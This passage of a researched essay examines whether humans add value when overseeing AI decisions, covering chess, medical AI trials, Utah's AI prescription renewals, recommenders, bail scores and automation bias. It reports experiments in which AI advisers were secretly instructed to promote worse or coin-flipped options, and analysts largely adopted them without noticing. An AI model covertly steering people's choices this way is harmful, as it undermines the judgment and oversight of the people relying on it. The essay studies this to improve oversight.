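This was a clever way to check a program that plays better than its user, but it depended on the engines making different mistakes. As engines improved, the strongest one became the best in almost every kind of position, so choosing between them helped less. Neural networks made engines much better at slow strategic play. DeepMind used them in AlphaZero in 2017, and the developers of the popular engine Stockfish adopted them in 2020. As searches became faster, there were also fewer positions in which a person could help by deciding where the engine should look harder.

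Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) dates the last win by an unaided human over an unaided computer to 2005, presumably counting only top programs in serious play. It also says that engines alone had overtaken the best human-engine teams by 2017. The 2017 date is less certain, since organisers held few big freestyle tournaments in those years.

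### What is left in correspondence chess

In correspondence chess, opponents exchange moves over days or weeks. Its world championship allows players to use chess engines, and a person chooses every move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation runs the championship in four stages, according to the reference article *World Correspondence Chess Championship*, so the finalists are very good at whatever people can still contribute.

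They rarely beat each other. In recent finals, well over four games in five have ended in draws. Some of the others were decided because a player entered the wrong move, ran out of time or died. In the few remaining games, one player outplayed the other, usually by steering towards a position that the engines misjudged at first and analysing it for longer.

But the share of draws is an imprecise measure of how much the human adds. Both sides have a human, so it shows how little the finalists differ. Perfect play by both sides also probably leads to a draw. A better test would be to enter an engine that always plays its first choice. If it scored as well as the finalists, the humans' choices would be adding nothing to the results.

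### What carries over to medicine

Chess fits the earlier arithmetic, since people had fewer mistakes to correct as engines got stronger. It is harder to tell whether medicine has reached the point where people no longer help, because people and machines are much easier to compare in chess.

Unlike a chess engine, which has the complete position, medical software has only the data someone enters. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and judges a lump to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probably cancerous. The endocrinologist may have information from the examination that the tool lacks. This is the best kind of reason to expect a clinician to override the tool correctly. However, it supports having a person collect the evidence, not necessarily giving that person the final say. If the clinician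 could enter the missing observations, the software might make the better decision.

Chess players also agree on what counts as winning, but two patients with the same disease may reasonably want different treatments. For example, one may accept more side effects than the other in exchange for a longer life. More accurate diagnosis can't settle that choice. The choice isn't really the physician's either, so this is a stronger reason to give the patient a say than to give the physician one.

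The third difference is feedback. AlphaZero learned by playing millions of games against itself, each with a clear result, and nobody suffered when it lost. Medical mistakes can take years to discover, and developers can't let an AI learn by mistreating millions of patients. This makes it harder to show that a medical AI is better than physicians. Slow feedback also makes it harder for physicians to learn from their mistakes, so this difference doesn't clearly favour them.

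### Physicians with GPT-4

The best-known trial of physicians working with a language model is now mainly of historical interest. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of them could use conventional references, and half could also use OpenAI's GPT-4. Graders scored the final diagnosis and the reasoning, such as which findings counted for and against each possibility.

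The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with GPT-4 therefore did considerably worse than the model alone, even though they could have copied its answers. One explanation is that the researchers wrote the prompt when GPT-4 worked alone, while the physicians had no training in how to use it.

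*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), a later trial by many of the same researchers, tested 92 physicians on deciding what to do for a patient rather than on diagnosis. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without, a clear improvement, but took about two minutes longer per case. They did about as well as GPT-4 alone, so there was still no sign that physicians improved on the model's answers.

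*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits to clinics in Kenya, where some clinicians had an AI tool that checked their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. These clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without the tool. This result with real patients is more impressive than a good score on written cases. But letting the AI treat patients alone for comparison wasn't an option, so the study shows that the tool helped clinicians and can't show whether their final say added anything.

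### The case for leaving physicians out

In August 2026, the medical journal JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, by Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House adviser, with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They disagree with the physician Robert Wachter, who expects AI-aided physicians to provide the best care and AI alone to be medicine's "economy class". They argue that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at taking a history, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease, and that a physician who can correct it will probably make the results worse.

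Medical Economics lists the main studies they cite for AI's superiority:

| Task and system | AI | Physicians | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a medical history (Google's AMIE) | Favourable rating in 85% | Favourable rating in 50% | 159 simulated consultations |
| Diagnosis (OpenAI's o3) | Right diagnosis first in 60% | Right diagnosis first in 15.9% | 377 complex real cases; physicians saw 302 |
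| Diagnosis on a budget (Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator) | Right about four times as often, at 19.1% lower cost | No colleagues, textbooks or internet | 56 difficult cases |
| Adjusting insulin (a voice assistant) | Best dose after a median of 15 days | More than 56 days | Patients with type 2 diabetes |

The differences are large, and the systems are older than the best available in late 2026. But Microsoft's comparison put the physicians at a disadvantage, since they would normally look things up or ask a colleague. In the two diagnosis studies, someone had already gathered each patient's information and written it up as a case, which is a substantial part of a physician's work. Only the insulin trial involved treating real patients.

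None of these comparisons includes physicians who could overrule the same AI. Emanuel and colleagues base their claim that oversight makes care worse on the 106 pooled experiments discussed earlier and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies. The review found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone. That supports the view that the physicians added nothing, which is a weaker claim than that they did harm.

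An AI can also be far more accurate than physicians and still make enough mistakes for them to improve its results. To raise o3's 60% accuracy on hard cases, a physician needs to be only just over 1.5 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. But physicians who get 16% of such cases right on their own may not correct many errors. If they corrected a tenth of them, they would have to spoil fewer than about 7% of the right answers to improve the overall result.

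Emanuel and colleagues give two reasons to think physicians would fail such a test. First, about 75% of studies on the subject find that people distrust algorithms and overrule them even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate, and the effect is strongest among highly trained experts. Second, physicians may lose skill as they rely more on AI. The first reason seems stronger for now because it concerns how physicians treat good advice today.

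The essay acknowledges substantial caveats. Most of the evidence comes from simulations, and the rules on liability, regulation and payment make it difficult to test AI alone in real clinics. A few studies since 2024 found physicians as good as AI or better, including at diagnosing atypical cases and paroxysmal atrial fibrillation (an intermittent heart-rhythm disorder). Language models still behave unpredictably when testers try to trip them up. Surgery, childbirth and other physical work need people anyway. The essay therefore limits its prediction to "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030.

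Two of the four authors have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs the health AI company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. These interests don't refute the essay, but they are a reason to give more weight to the studies than to the authors' choice of which to emphasise.

The American Medical Association (AMA) also has an interest, since it represents the physicians whose work is in question. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that physicians "have to be in the loop" (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). He asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in an emergency room, and said that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine. A framework the AMA released that week lists human connection, clinical judgment and stewardship of technology among physicians' lasting responsibilities.

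Whyte may be right about the emergency room, but the example doesn't address most of the disagreement. Emanuel and colleagues accept that a patient with chest pain needs people to examine them and perhaps to operate. The harder case is a patient with stable high blood pressure whose dose needs adjusting, because the work is almost entirely reading numbers and choosing a drug. Human connection is a good reason for such a patient to see a physician, but it doesn't obviously justify the physician overruling the AI about the dose.

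A better reply is that the studies measured only part of medical practice. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in BMJ Digital Health & AI, accepts that AI alone can outperform people who have access to the same AI. But it compares these tests to licensing exams, which isolate reasoning from the rest of practice. A physician who passes the exam still has to show good results with patients, and the same should apply to AI. This supports testing AI in trials with patients, but it would no longer support keeping a human in charge if AI alone did well in them.

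### Eye screening without a physician

In some areas of medicine, software already decides individual cases. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which checks retinal photographs of adults with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy. A staff member in an ordinary clinic takes the photographs. Without a clinician having to interpret them first, the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in 12 months.

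In the trial that led to the authorisation, the software correctly identified 87.4% of patients who had more than mild disease and 89.5% of those who did not. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have more than mild disease. The software would refer about 87 of them, along with about 95 people who don't have it. The specialist sees everyone referred, so a human still catches the false alarms. But about 13 people with the disease would be among the 818 who go home with an all-clear. To find them, a physician would have to examine the photographs of all 818, which is most of the work the software was supposed to save.

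The case for having a physician check everything is weaker if many patients would not get an eye exam without the AI. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes either to an AI exam during a clinic visit or to a referral to an eye-care provider. Everyone in the AI group had the exam, but only 22% of the referral group had one within six months. Even though the AI exam misses about one case in eight, it is much better than a referral that most patients don't follow up on.

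The software suits this role because the task is narrow, the photograph contains most of the relevant evidence, and a specialist examines the patient before any treatment. This task is closer to chess than most of medicine is, so the software's success is only limited evidence for automating decisions where important information may be missing.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Since January 2026, Utah has allowed the company Doctronic to use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the AI to renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance.

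A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The system checks a national prescription database for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health. If everything fits its guidelines, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy; otherwise it refers the case to a physician. The patient or the pharmacist can ask for a physician at any point.

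The agreement removes the physician from individual decisions in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000, a physician reviews every renewal afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

In the first phase, a person reviews renewals before they take effect. In the later phases, most renewals take effect without that review, so a reviewer may not find a mistake until after the patient has taken the pills. The agreement also shields physicians from some licensing penalties if their only role is to be the named prescriber, so a prescription can carry the name of a doctor who did not decide on it.

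Seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that physicians were still reviewing the AI's decisions in the pilot's first phase. Headlines about AI prescribing without a doctor were therefore premature. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the count of 250 applies separately to each group of medicines, which may explain the slow progress. From January to September, patients made 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600. The agreement, signed in October 2025, ran for 12 months and could be extended once. Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available in November 2026.

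Results from the first five months show why agreement with physicians is an ambiguous measure. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When that physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two accepted 97% of the recommended renewals, a figure the company has publicised. So the second physician sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the disagreements. The first physician may have been too cautious or the second too lenient, and only the patients' later outcomes could show which overrides were right.

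The AI also declined to renew in 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of those refusals overly cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would save some patients a delay, but it would probably let through more renewals that a physician should stop. Nonalgorithmic reports 13 renewals that raised safety concerns and on which both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI.

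In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the arrangement only after the fact, and called for its suspension. The state replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. The American College of Physicians made the more basic objection that a refill request may be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. Doctronic answers in its proposal that most Utah counties are short of primary care physicians, and that clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. If so, the AI may ask more questions than the doctor it replaces.

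The system's access to patient data is a bigger problem than its reasoning. Some drugs on the list, such as levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid, require blood tests to use safely. Researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine, whom Nonalgorithmic quotes, found nothing in the public documents to show that the system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they write. The agreement requires the AI to ask whether patients have had the appropriate tests, but a patient can truthfully answer yes without knowing that the result was abnormal.

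## Recommendations: how advice shapes the choice it is meant to inform

A person who can reject every proposal still chooses from what the software shows them. Film and shopping sites are low-stakes examples.

### How a recommender narrows the choice

A streaming service can't show a viewer its whole catalogue. It uses a recommender system, software that predicts what each user will like, which works in four steps:

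1. It selects candidates, perhaps a few hundred films that people with similar histories watched.
2. It scores each candidate, for instance by the chance that this viewer will watch it to the end.
3. It ranks the candidates by score, often with adjustments for variety or for titles the company wants to promote.
4. It displays the top of the list, and the viewer picks one.

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes a system that narrows millions of videos to hundreds of candidates and then to the dozens shown on screen. The user makes the final choice among those dozens, but the system filters out the rest before the user can consider them.

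The order of items on the screen also affects what people choose. This effect is hard to measure because the best items usually come first, so people may pick them on merit. Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem in *It's Good to Be First* by studying a weekly email that announced new economics papers in an effectively random order. Subscribers were about 30% more likely to view or download the paper at the top, and researchers were about 30% more likely to cite it over the next two years. Many of these readers were economists choosing what to read in their own field.

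With films, a bad pick costs only a dull evening, after which the viewer knows it was bad and can choose again.

Even so, the arrangement depends on the adviser having roughly the same aim as the user. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about everyday decisions, such as buying a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a friend. The researchers had secretly instructed some advisers to promote a worse option. Those advisers shifted people's preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. More than three-quarters of the people who used them still called them helpful, so users' satisfaction is weak evidence that the advice was good.

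### Bail, credit and treatment

The same four steps can produce a list of loan applicants. Suppose a bank's software scores 1,000 applications and shows a loan officer the top 200, and the officer approves 100 of them. The software has turned down 800 people and the officer 100.

Most of what made the film list harmless is missing here. The officer doesn't live with the result, and the applicants may not get another chance. Nobody learns whether the 800 would have repaid, so the bank can't easily tell whether the software was wrong about them. Judges have a similar problem with bail, because a defendant who stays in jail can't show that they would have come back for trial.

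The scoring step also contains a decision that the officer never sees. Ji (2026) points out in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that need becomes a predicted cost and merit becomes a score before anyone makes the final choice. If a hospital ranks patients by the predicted cost of their care, people who are very ill but rarely see a doctor may rank near the bottom, and the reviewing physician may never see their cases.

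Scores can also change how much weight people give to risk. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, asked 2,140 members of the public to make simulated decisions about bail and government loans. When shown a risk score, participants became more cautious about lending and gave out 8.3% less aid. In the bail cases, they reacted more strongly to increases in risk, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9%. These shifts worked against any benefit from better predictions. The score measured only the risk of releasing someone, but a bail decision must also weigh the harm of jailing a person whom no court has convicted.

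Those participants were not judges, and real judges may pay much less attention to a score. In 2011 Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) examines the effects using data on more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants they released rose only slightly, and even these changes faded as the judges returned to their old habits. Unlike people facing a problem for the first time, these judges had habits formed over many similar cases, and they probably expected more blame for a bad release than for an unnecessary detention.

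### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

An AI agent that does most of the work has many more chances to influence a decision than a risk score does. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert makes the decisions that matter. In October 2026, *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reported a randomised trial of that assumption.

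In the study, 50 professionals in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what, each spent about an hour working on a case with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In the case, a fictional farming cooperative subsidised an advisory service for its members, and its board had to decide whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. Extending it was worthwhile if it raised productivity by about 3–4%, but the board had not said how to measure productivity.

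The analysts therefore had to make four choices to reach a recommendation, each with two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces the researchers' diagram of the options. The share of analysts who followed the agent on each choice comes from a Chinese news report, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026).

| Choice | One option | The other option | Followed the agent |
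|---|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | Every farm equally | By how much each produces | 90% |
| How to compare them | Changes before and after farms enrolled | Levels of productivity, adjusted for other differences | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Those that enrolled | The full membership | 81% |

Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to push it past the board's threshold or pull it below.

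For each analyst, a virtual coin flip determined which option the agent would favour on each of the four choices and on the final recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to make the strongest honest case for that option without inventing or concealing data. It could change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips.

Participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time on the four analytical choices. A coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, so the expected figure would be 50% if the agent had no influence. Assuming nobody picked an option just because the agent opposed it, the agent's preference determined about 72% of the choices (95% confidence interval 60% to 83%). The other 28% would have been the same whichever option the agent favoured, and half of those matched its preference by chance.

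KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that on 77% of the choices the agent argued for its side before the analyst had taken one, so many analysts probably had no opinion to overturn. But in the 38 instances where an analyst had already stated a preference, they still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, compared with 6% when it agreed. 新智元 recounts that one analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background and writing a detailed plan, then abandoned two points of it after the agent argued for something else.

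The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured ending the service. The estimated effect was 17 points, with a *p*-value of 0.069. If the agent had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 7% of the time, slightly above the usual 5% threshold.

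In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Herdağdelen and colleagues used only the coin flips for the four earlier choices to predict the recommendations to extend or end the service. They were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. By the time the analysts reached the recommendation, their estimate was already above or below the threshold, so little remained to decide. If a manager had required only that a person write the recommendation, that person would have controlled the least important of the five decisions.

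### What the analysts said afterwards

When the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

These figures don't prove that the analysts were deceiving others or themselves. They were asked why they had chosen one option over the other, and a person who finds an argument convincing will naturally give it as the reason. But anyone who read only their explanations could not have told how much the agent had contributed. Their confidence didn't show it either, since analysts who followed the agent on every choice gave their recommendation an average confidence of 71 out of 100, and those who departed from it at least once gave 73.

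People missed this kind of influence long before AI. The Transmitter describes a study in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The listed prices swayed the agents' valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgment.

### How far the trial can be trusted

The study's design partly explains the 86%. The researchers secretly instructed the agent to argue for one side of each question, which most companies don't do. The case was fictional, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming, so they had less reason to disagree than a specialist would. Nearly a third had two years' experience or less. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, which weakens the protection against adjusting the plan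 to suit the results.

An agent without hidden instructions is not necessarily neutral. When the researchers ran the agent without them, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. The researchers could measure the agent's influence because the coin flips gave different analysts different advice. In ordinary use everyone would get much the same advice, and nobody could tell from the results how many people would have chosen differently without it.

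Other results from the trial favour the agent. Another 11 analysts chose to work without it, and reviewers who did not know who had used it found serious errors of method or coding in the work of six of them, compared with three of the 50 analyses done with the agent. Analysts typically finished in 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without it. The gap in errors is too large to put down to chance, but the 11 had chosen their own group, so they may have differed from the others in skill or effort.

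But more delegation isn't always better. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) followed 20 professionals who all used the same agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined what the agent produced, but finished less. By contrast, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that neither experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence in the Anthropic trial. The results may differ because expertise helps people find mistakes, and the options in the Anthropic trial weren't mistakes. Both studies had so few participants that this is only a guess.

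### Formal and real authority

Economists have terms for this situation. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what gets decided. A well-informed subordinate can have real authority without formal authority, because a boss who knows little about the options will usually approve what the subordinate proposes rather than risk a disastrous choice by deciding blindly.

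In their model, the boss learns enough to choose well with probability *E*, which takes effort, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. A boss who is informed picks the best option, worth *B*. A boss who isn't approves the subordinate's proposal, worth α*B* on average, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely their interests match. Before subtracting the cost of the effort, the boss can expect:

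*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*

In a simple model, a boss knows which option is best with probability *E*, and a subordinate knows which option they prefer with probability *e*. The subordinate has real authority when only the subordinate is informed, which happens in (1 − *E*)*e* of cases. The boss gains *B* from the best option and nothing otherwise, and the subordinate's preferred option is also the boss's best with probability α. Being informed is therefore worth *B*(1 − *e*α) more to the boss than being uninformed. That difference is 75% of *B* if *e* and α are both 0.5, but only about 10% if both are 0.95, in which case studying the options may no longer be worth the trouble.

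If an AI takes the subordinate's place, α measures how well its proposals fit what the person would have chosen if informed. The better the AI gets, the less reason the person has to study the case, so real authority passes to the AI even if the person is neither lazy nor biased. A heavy caseload has the same effect because it makes each case harder to study. In the model, the boss knows α, but the analysts in the trial didn't. They had no way to tell that the agent's preferences on the four choices were random.

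### Several approvals from one model

Organisations often ask for a second or third signature on important decisions. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and judge independently, all three will be wrong in fewer than 1% of cases. If they all accept the answer of one model that is right 80% of the time, all three will be wrong in 20% of cases, even though the file will contain the same three signatures.

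The analysts in the trial were somewhere in between. If three of them worked separately with agents that favoured the same option, and each followed the agent 86% of the time, all three would choose the same option about 64% of the time, compared with 25% if each had tossed a coin. A manager might take their agreement as strong confirmation, even though it mostly reflects a preference the three agents shared. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of this false consensus, including in reviews of whether AI itself is safe.

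Shared preferences don't always change the answer. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), two coding agents each made 20 independent attempts to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Telling the agents to start from a particular belief changed their methods, but not their overall estimates or verdicts. In the farming case, however, the choice of method could decide which side of the threshold the estimate fell on. An organisation that relies on several approvals therefore needs to know whether the reviewers formed their views separately and whether the result would hold under different methods.

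### Physicians and a wrong label

Advice can also affect the evidence people need to find out that it is wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with physicians who treated a made-up disease with a made-up drug. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified half as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

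The labels had no bearing on how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians gave it to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients but only 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct answer was 50 for both, so they overestimated the drug mainly in the patients they treated more often.

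In the second experiment, with 118 different physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, when the correct rating was zero.

The label affected what the physicians could learn. To discover that a drug is useless, a physician has to see how patients do without it. A typical physician in the second experiment withheld the drug from only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, which left few untreated patients for comparison. Most of the treated patients got better, and the drug seemed to be the reason.

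Vinas and colleagues concede that the physicians may have been acting sensibly. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and these doctors had no knowledge of the disease to check the label against. Nobody had told them whether the AI had passed any tests. This defence is fairly good for the first experiment. With 30 patients in each group, luck can easily produce a difference of 10 or 20 percentage points in recovery rates, so one physician's results could hardly rule out that the label was meaningful. The defence is weaker for the second experiment, where a typical physician gave the drug to about 35 of the 60 patients and withheld it from about 25. A useless drug would rarely look very effective in a comparison of that size. The physicians could have trusted the label and still noticed that untreated patients were recovering as often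 as treated ones.

### When it makes sense to defer

Following a better adviser is usually sensible. People who overrule a more accurate AI tend to lose accuracy, as the pooled experiments found. The analysts in the Anthropic trial had watched the agent write code that worked, so they had some grounds for trusting it on the next question too.

But an adviser can only be better by some standard. Coding errors have one, since the program either does what the analyst intended or doesn't. There is no such standard for weighting the farms. Counting every farm equally measures what the service does for a typical member, while weighting by production measures what it does for the cooperative's total output. The owners of a small farm and a large one could disagree about which matters more, and statistical skill would not show either of them to be wrong. The earlier formula for the accuracy of human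 review doesn't apply here, because accuracy can only be measured against a right answer.

If both options are defensible, an analyst can reasonably take the agent's, as long as they tell the board that they had to pick one. In the trial, though, the choices largely determined the recommendation, and the board would have read a confidently worded report with no sign that an equally respectable analysis supported the opposite recommendation.

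A better procedure is to have an AI agent run the analysis with every combination of choices. Four choices with two options each give 16 analyses, which an agent can run quickly. If the service clears the threshold in all 16, the board doesn't need to settle these choices. If it clears the threshold in only eight, the board needs to decide which farms and what kind of productivity it cares about. Turner similarly suggests having the agent state such choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. The analyst can then rely on the agent for the code without letting it decide what the cooperative values.

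Bail decisions divide in much the same way. If a score has a better record than a judge at predicting missed court dates, the judge may have good reason to defer to it on how likely a defendant is to miss one. But the score can't determine how high that likelihood must be to justify jail. If the screen shows only "high risk", whoever set the cut-off has already given the judge an answer to that question.

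## Whether people catch the AI's errors, and what helps them

An AI that reads a mammogram can be wrong, because the woman either has breast cancer or does not, whereas there may be no single right way to weight farms in a productivity study. A radiologist can in principle notice the AI's error. Researchers plant wrong advice to measure how often people notice it. This is *d* in the earlier formula, the share of the AI's wrong proposals that the person corrects.

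### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

Aviation researchers first described automation bias, which can make people act on a wrong prompt or overlook something because no prompt appeared. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a breast-screening experiment on each of these errors.

In one study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Radiologists who saw a wrong suggestion could rate the mammogram correctly only by overruling it, so 20% and 46% are direct measurements of *d*. The very experienced radiologists corrected more than twice the share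 of errors that the inexperienced ones did, but still missed over half.

In the other study, ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the median reader found 71% unaided but only 39% with the AI switched on. This kind of error is especially hard to guard against because there is no mark for the reader to question.

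Both experiments contained far more errors than a working system would make, and no patient depended on the answers. It is hard to know which way this biases the results. People may be more careful when the stakes are real, but the frequent errors gave participants more reason to be suspicious than they would have in a clinic.

### Why rare errors are hard to watch for

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate a job because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to watch in case the machine fails. But people are bad at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cited research in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on an uneventful display for more than about half an hour.

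A doctor who reviews an AI's output is in much the same position. If the AI gets one case in 100 wrong and the doctor reviews 50 a day, there is an error to catch about every other day.

Deferring can also be the sensible choice in each individual case. Suppose a doctor who is right 75% of the time answers yes-or-no questions alongside an AI that is right 96% of the time, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 cases, they will disagree on 27. The AI will be right in 24 of these and the doctor in three, so a doctor who always defers will end up with the right answer in eight out of nine disagreements. Deferring becomes a problem if the AI gets worse and the doctor keeps doing it.

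### Forty heart sounds

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were doctors still in training, and only 11 were experienced.

Participants could replay each sound, see it as a graph, and read a recommendation from an AI that had supposedly reached 96% accuracy in tests. The researchers had chosen the recommendations themselves. Nine of the first ten were right, then six of the next ten, then five, and none of the last ten.

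Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They did worse than the AI in the first block, but in the later blocks they did better than the AI and worse than people working without it. The unassisted figures come from the half of participants who had to answer before seeing each recommendation. The accuracy of those first answers did not change significantly over the experiment, so the recordings had not become harder.

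In the first block, participants were right 81% of the time with an AI that was right 90% of the time. By the formula, they must have overruled between about 10% and 21% of its correct recommendations, depending on how many of them caught its one mistake. Even if everyone caught it, they were only about five times as likely to overrule a wrong recommendation as a correct one. They would have needed to be nine times as likely to match the AI's accuracy.

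The AI was always wrong in the last block, so the 58% is the share of its errors that participants corrected. The heart sounds had only two possible answers, so someone who ignored the AI and tossed a coin would have corrected half. The 58% is therefore not necessarily a better result than the 46% for very experienced breast radiologists.

The participants could have noticed that the AI had become less reliable. A doctor who is right 75% of the time would disagree with the AI on about three cases in the first block and seven or eight in the last. If the AI were really 96% accurate, seven or more disagreements in ten cases would happen less than 1% of the time. As a further clue, the researchers paired each sound in the last block with the graph of a different recording. Yet only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned a decline in the AI's reliability unprompted, and only 18 did so when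 asked whether the system had changed.

Some participants seem to have doubted themselves instead. Among those who answered first, confidence in their first answers dropped even though the answers were as accurate as before. Participants' trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Schlicker and colleagues treat their explanation as tentative, but it makes sense mathematically, because if you believe the 96% figure, any one disagreement is probably your own mistake. The participants failed to consider how many disagreements there were in total.

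A hospital can detect an AI's failures more easily than a doctor can. Sánchez cites a commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which hundreds of American hospitals installed before anyone had tested it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw one alert at a time, so they could not easily have worked this out from their own patients. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to detect such failures because they can track results across many cases.

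In the heart-sound experiment, a decline that might take months in a clinic happened in one sitting. A slower decline would probably be even harder to notice, but a doctor with a real patient has more information than a recording provides.

### Physicians who had been trained to expect errors

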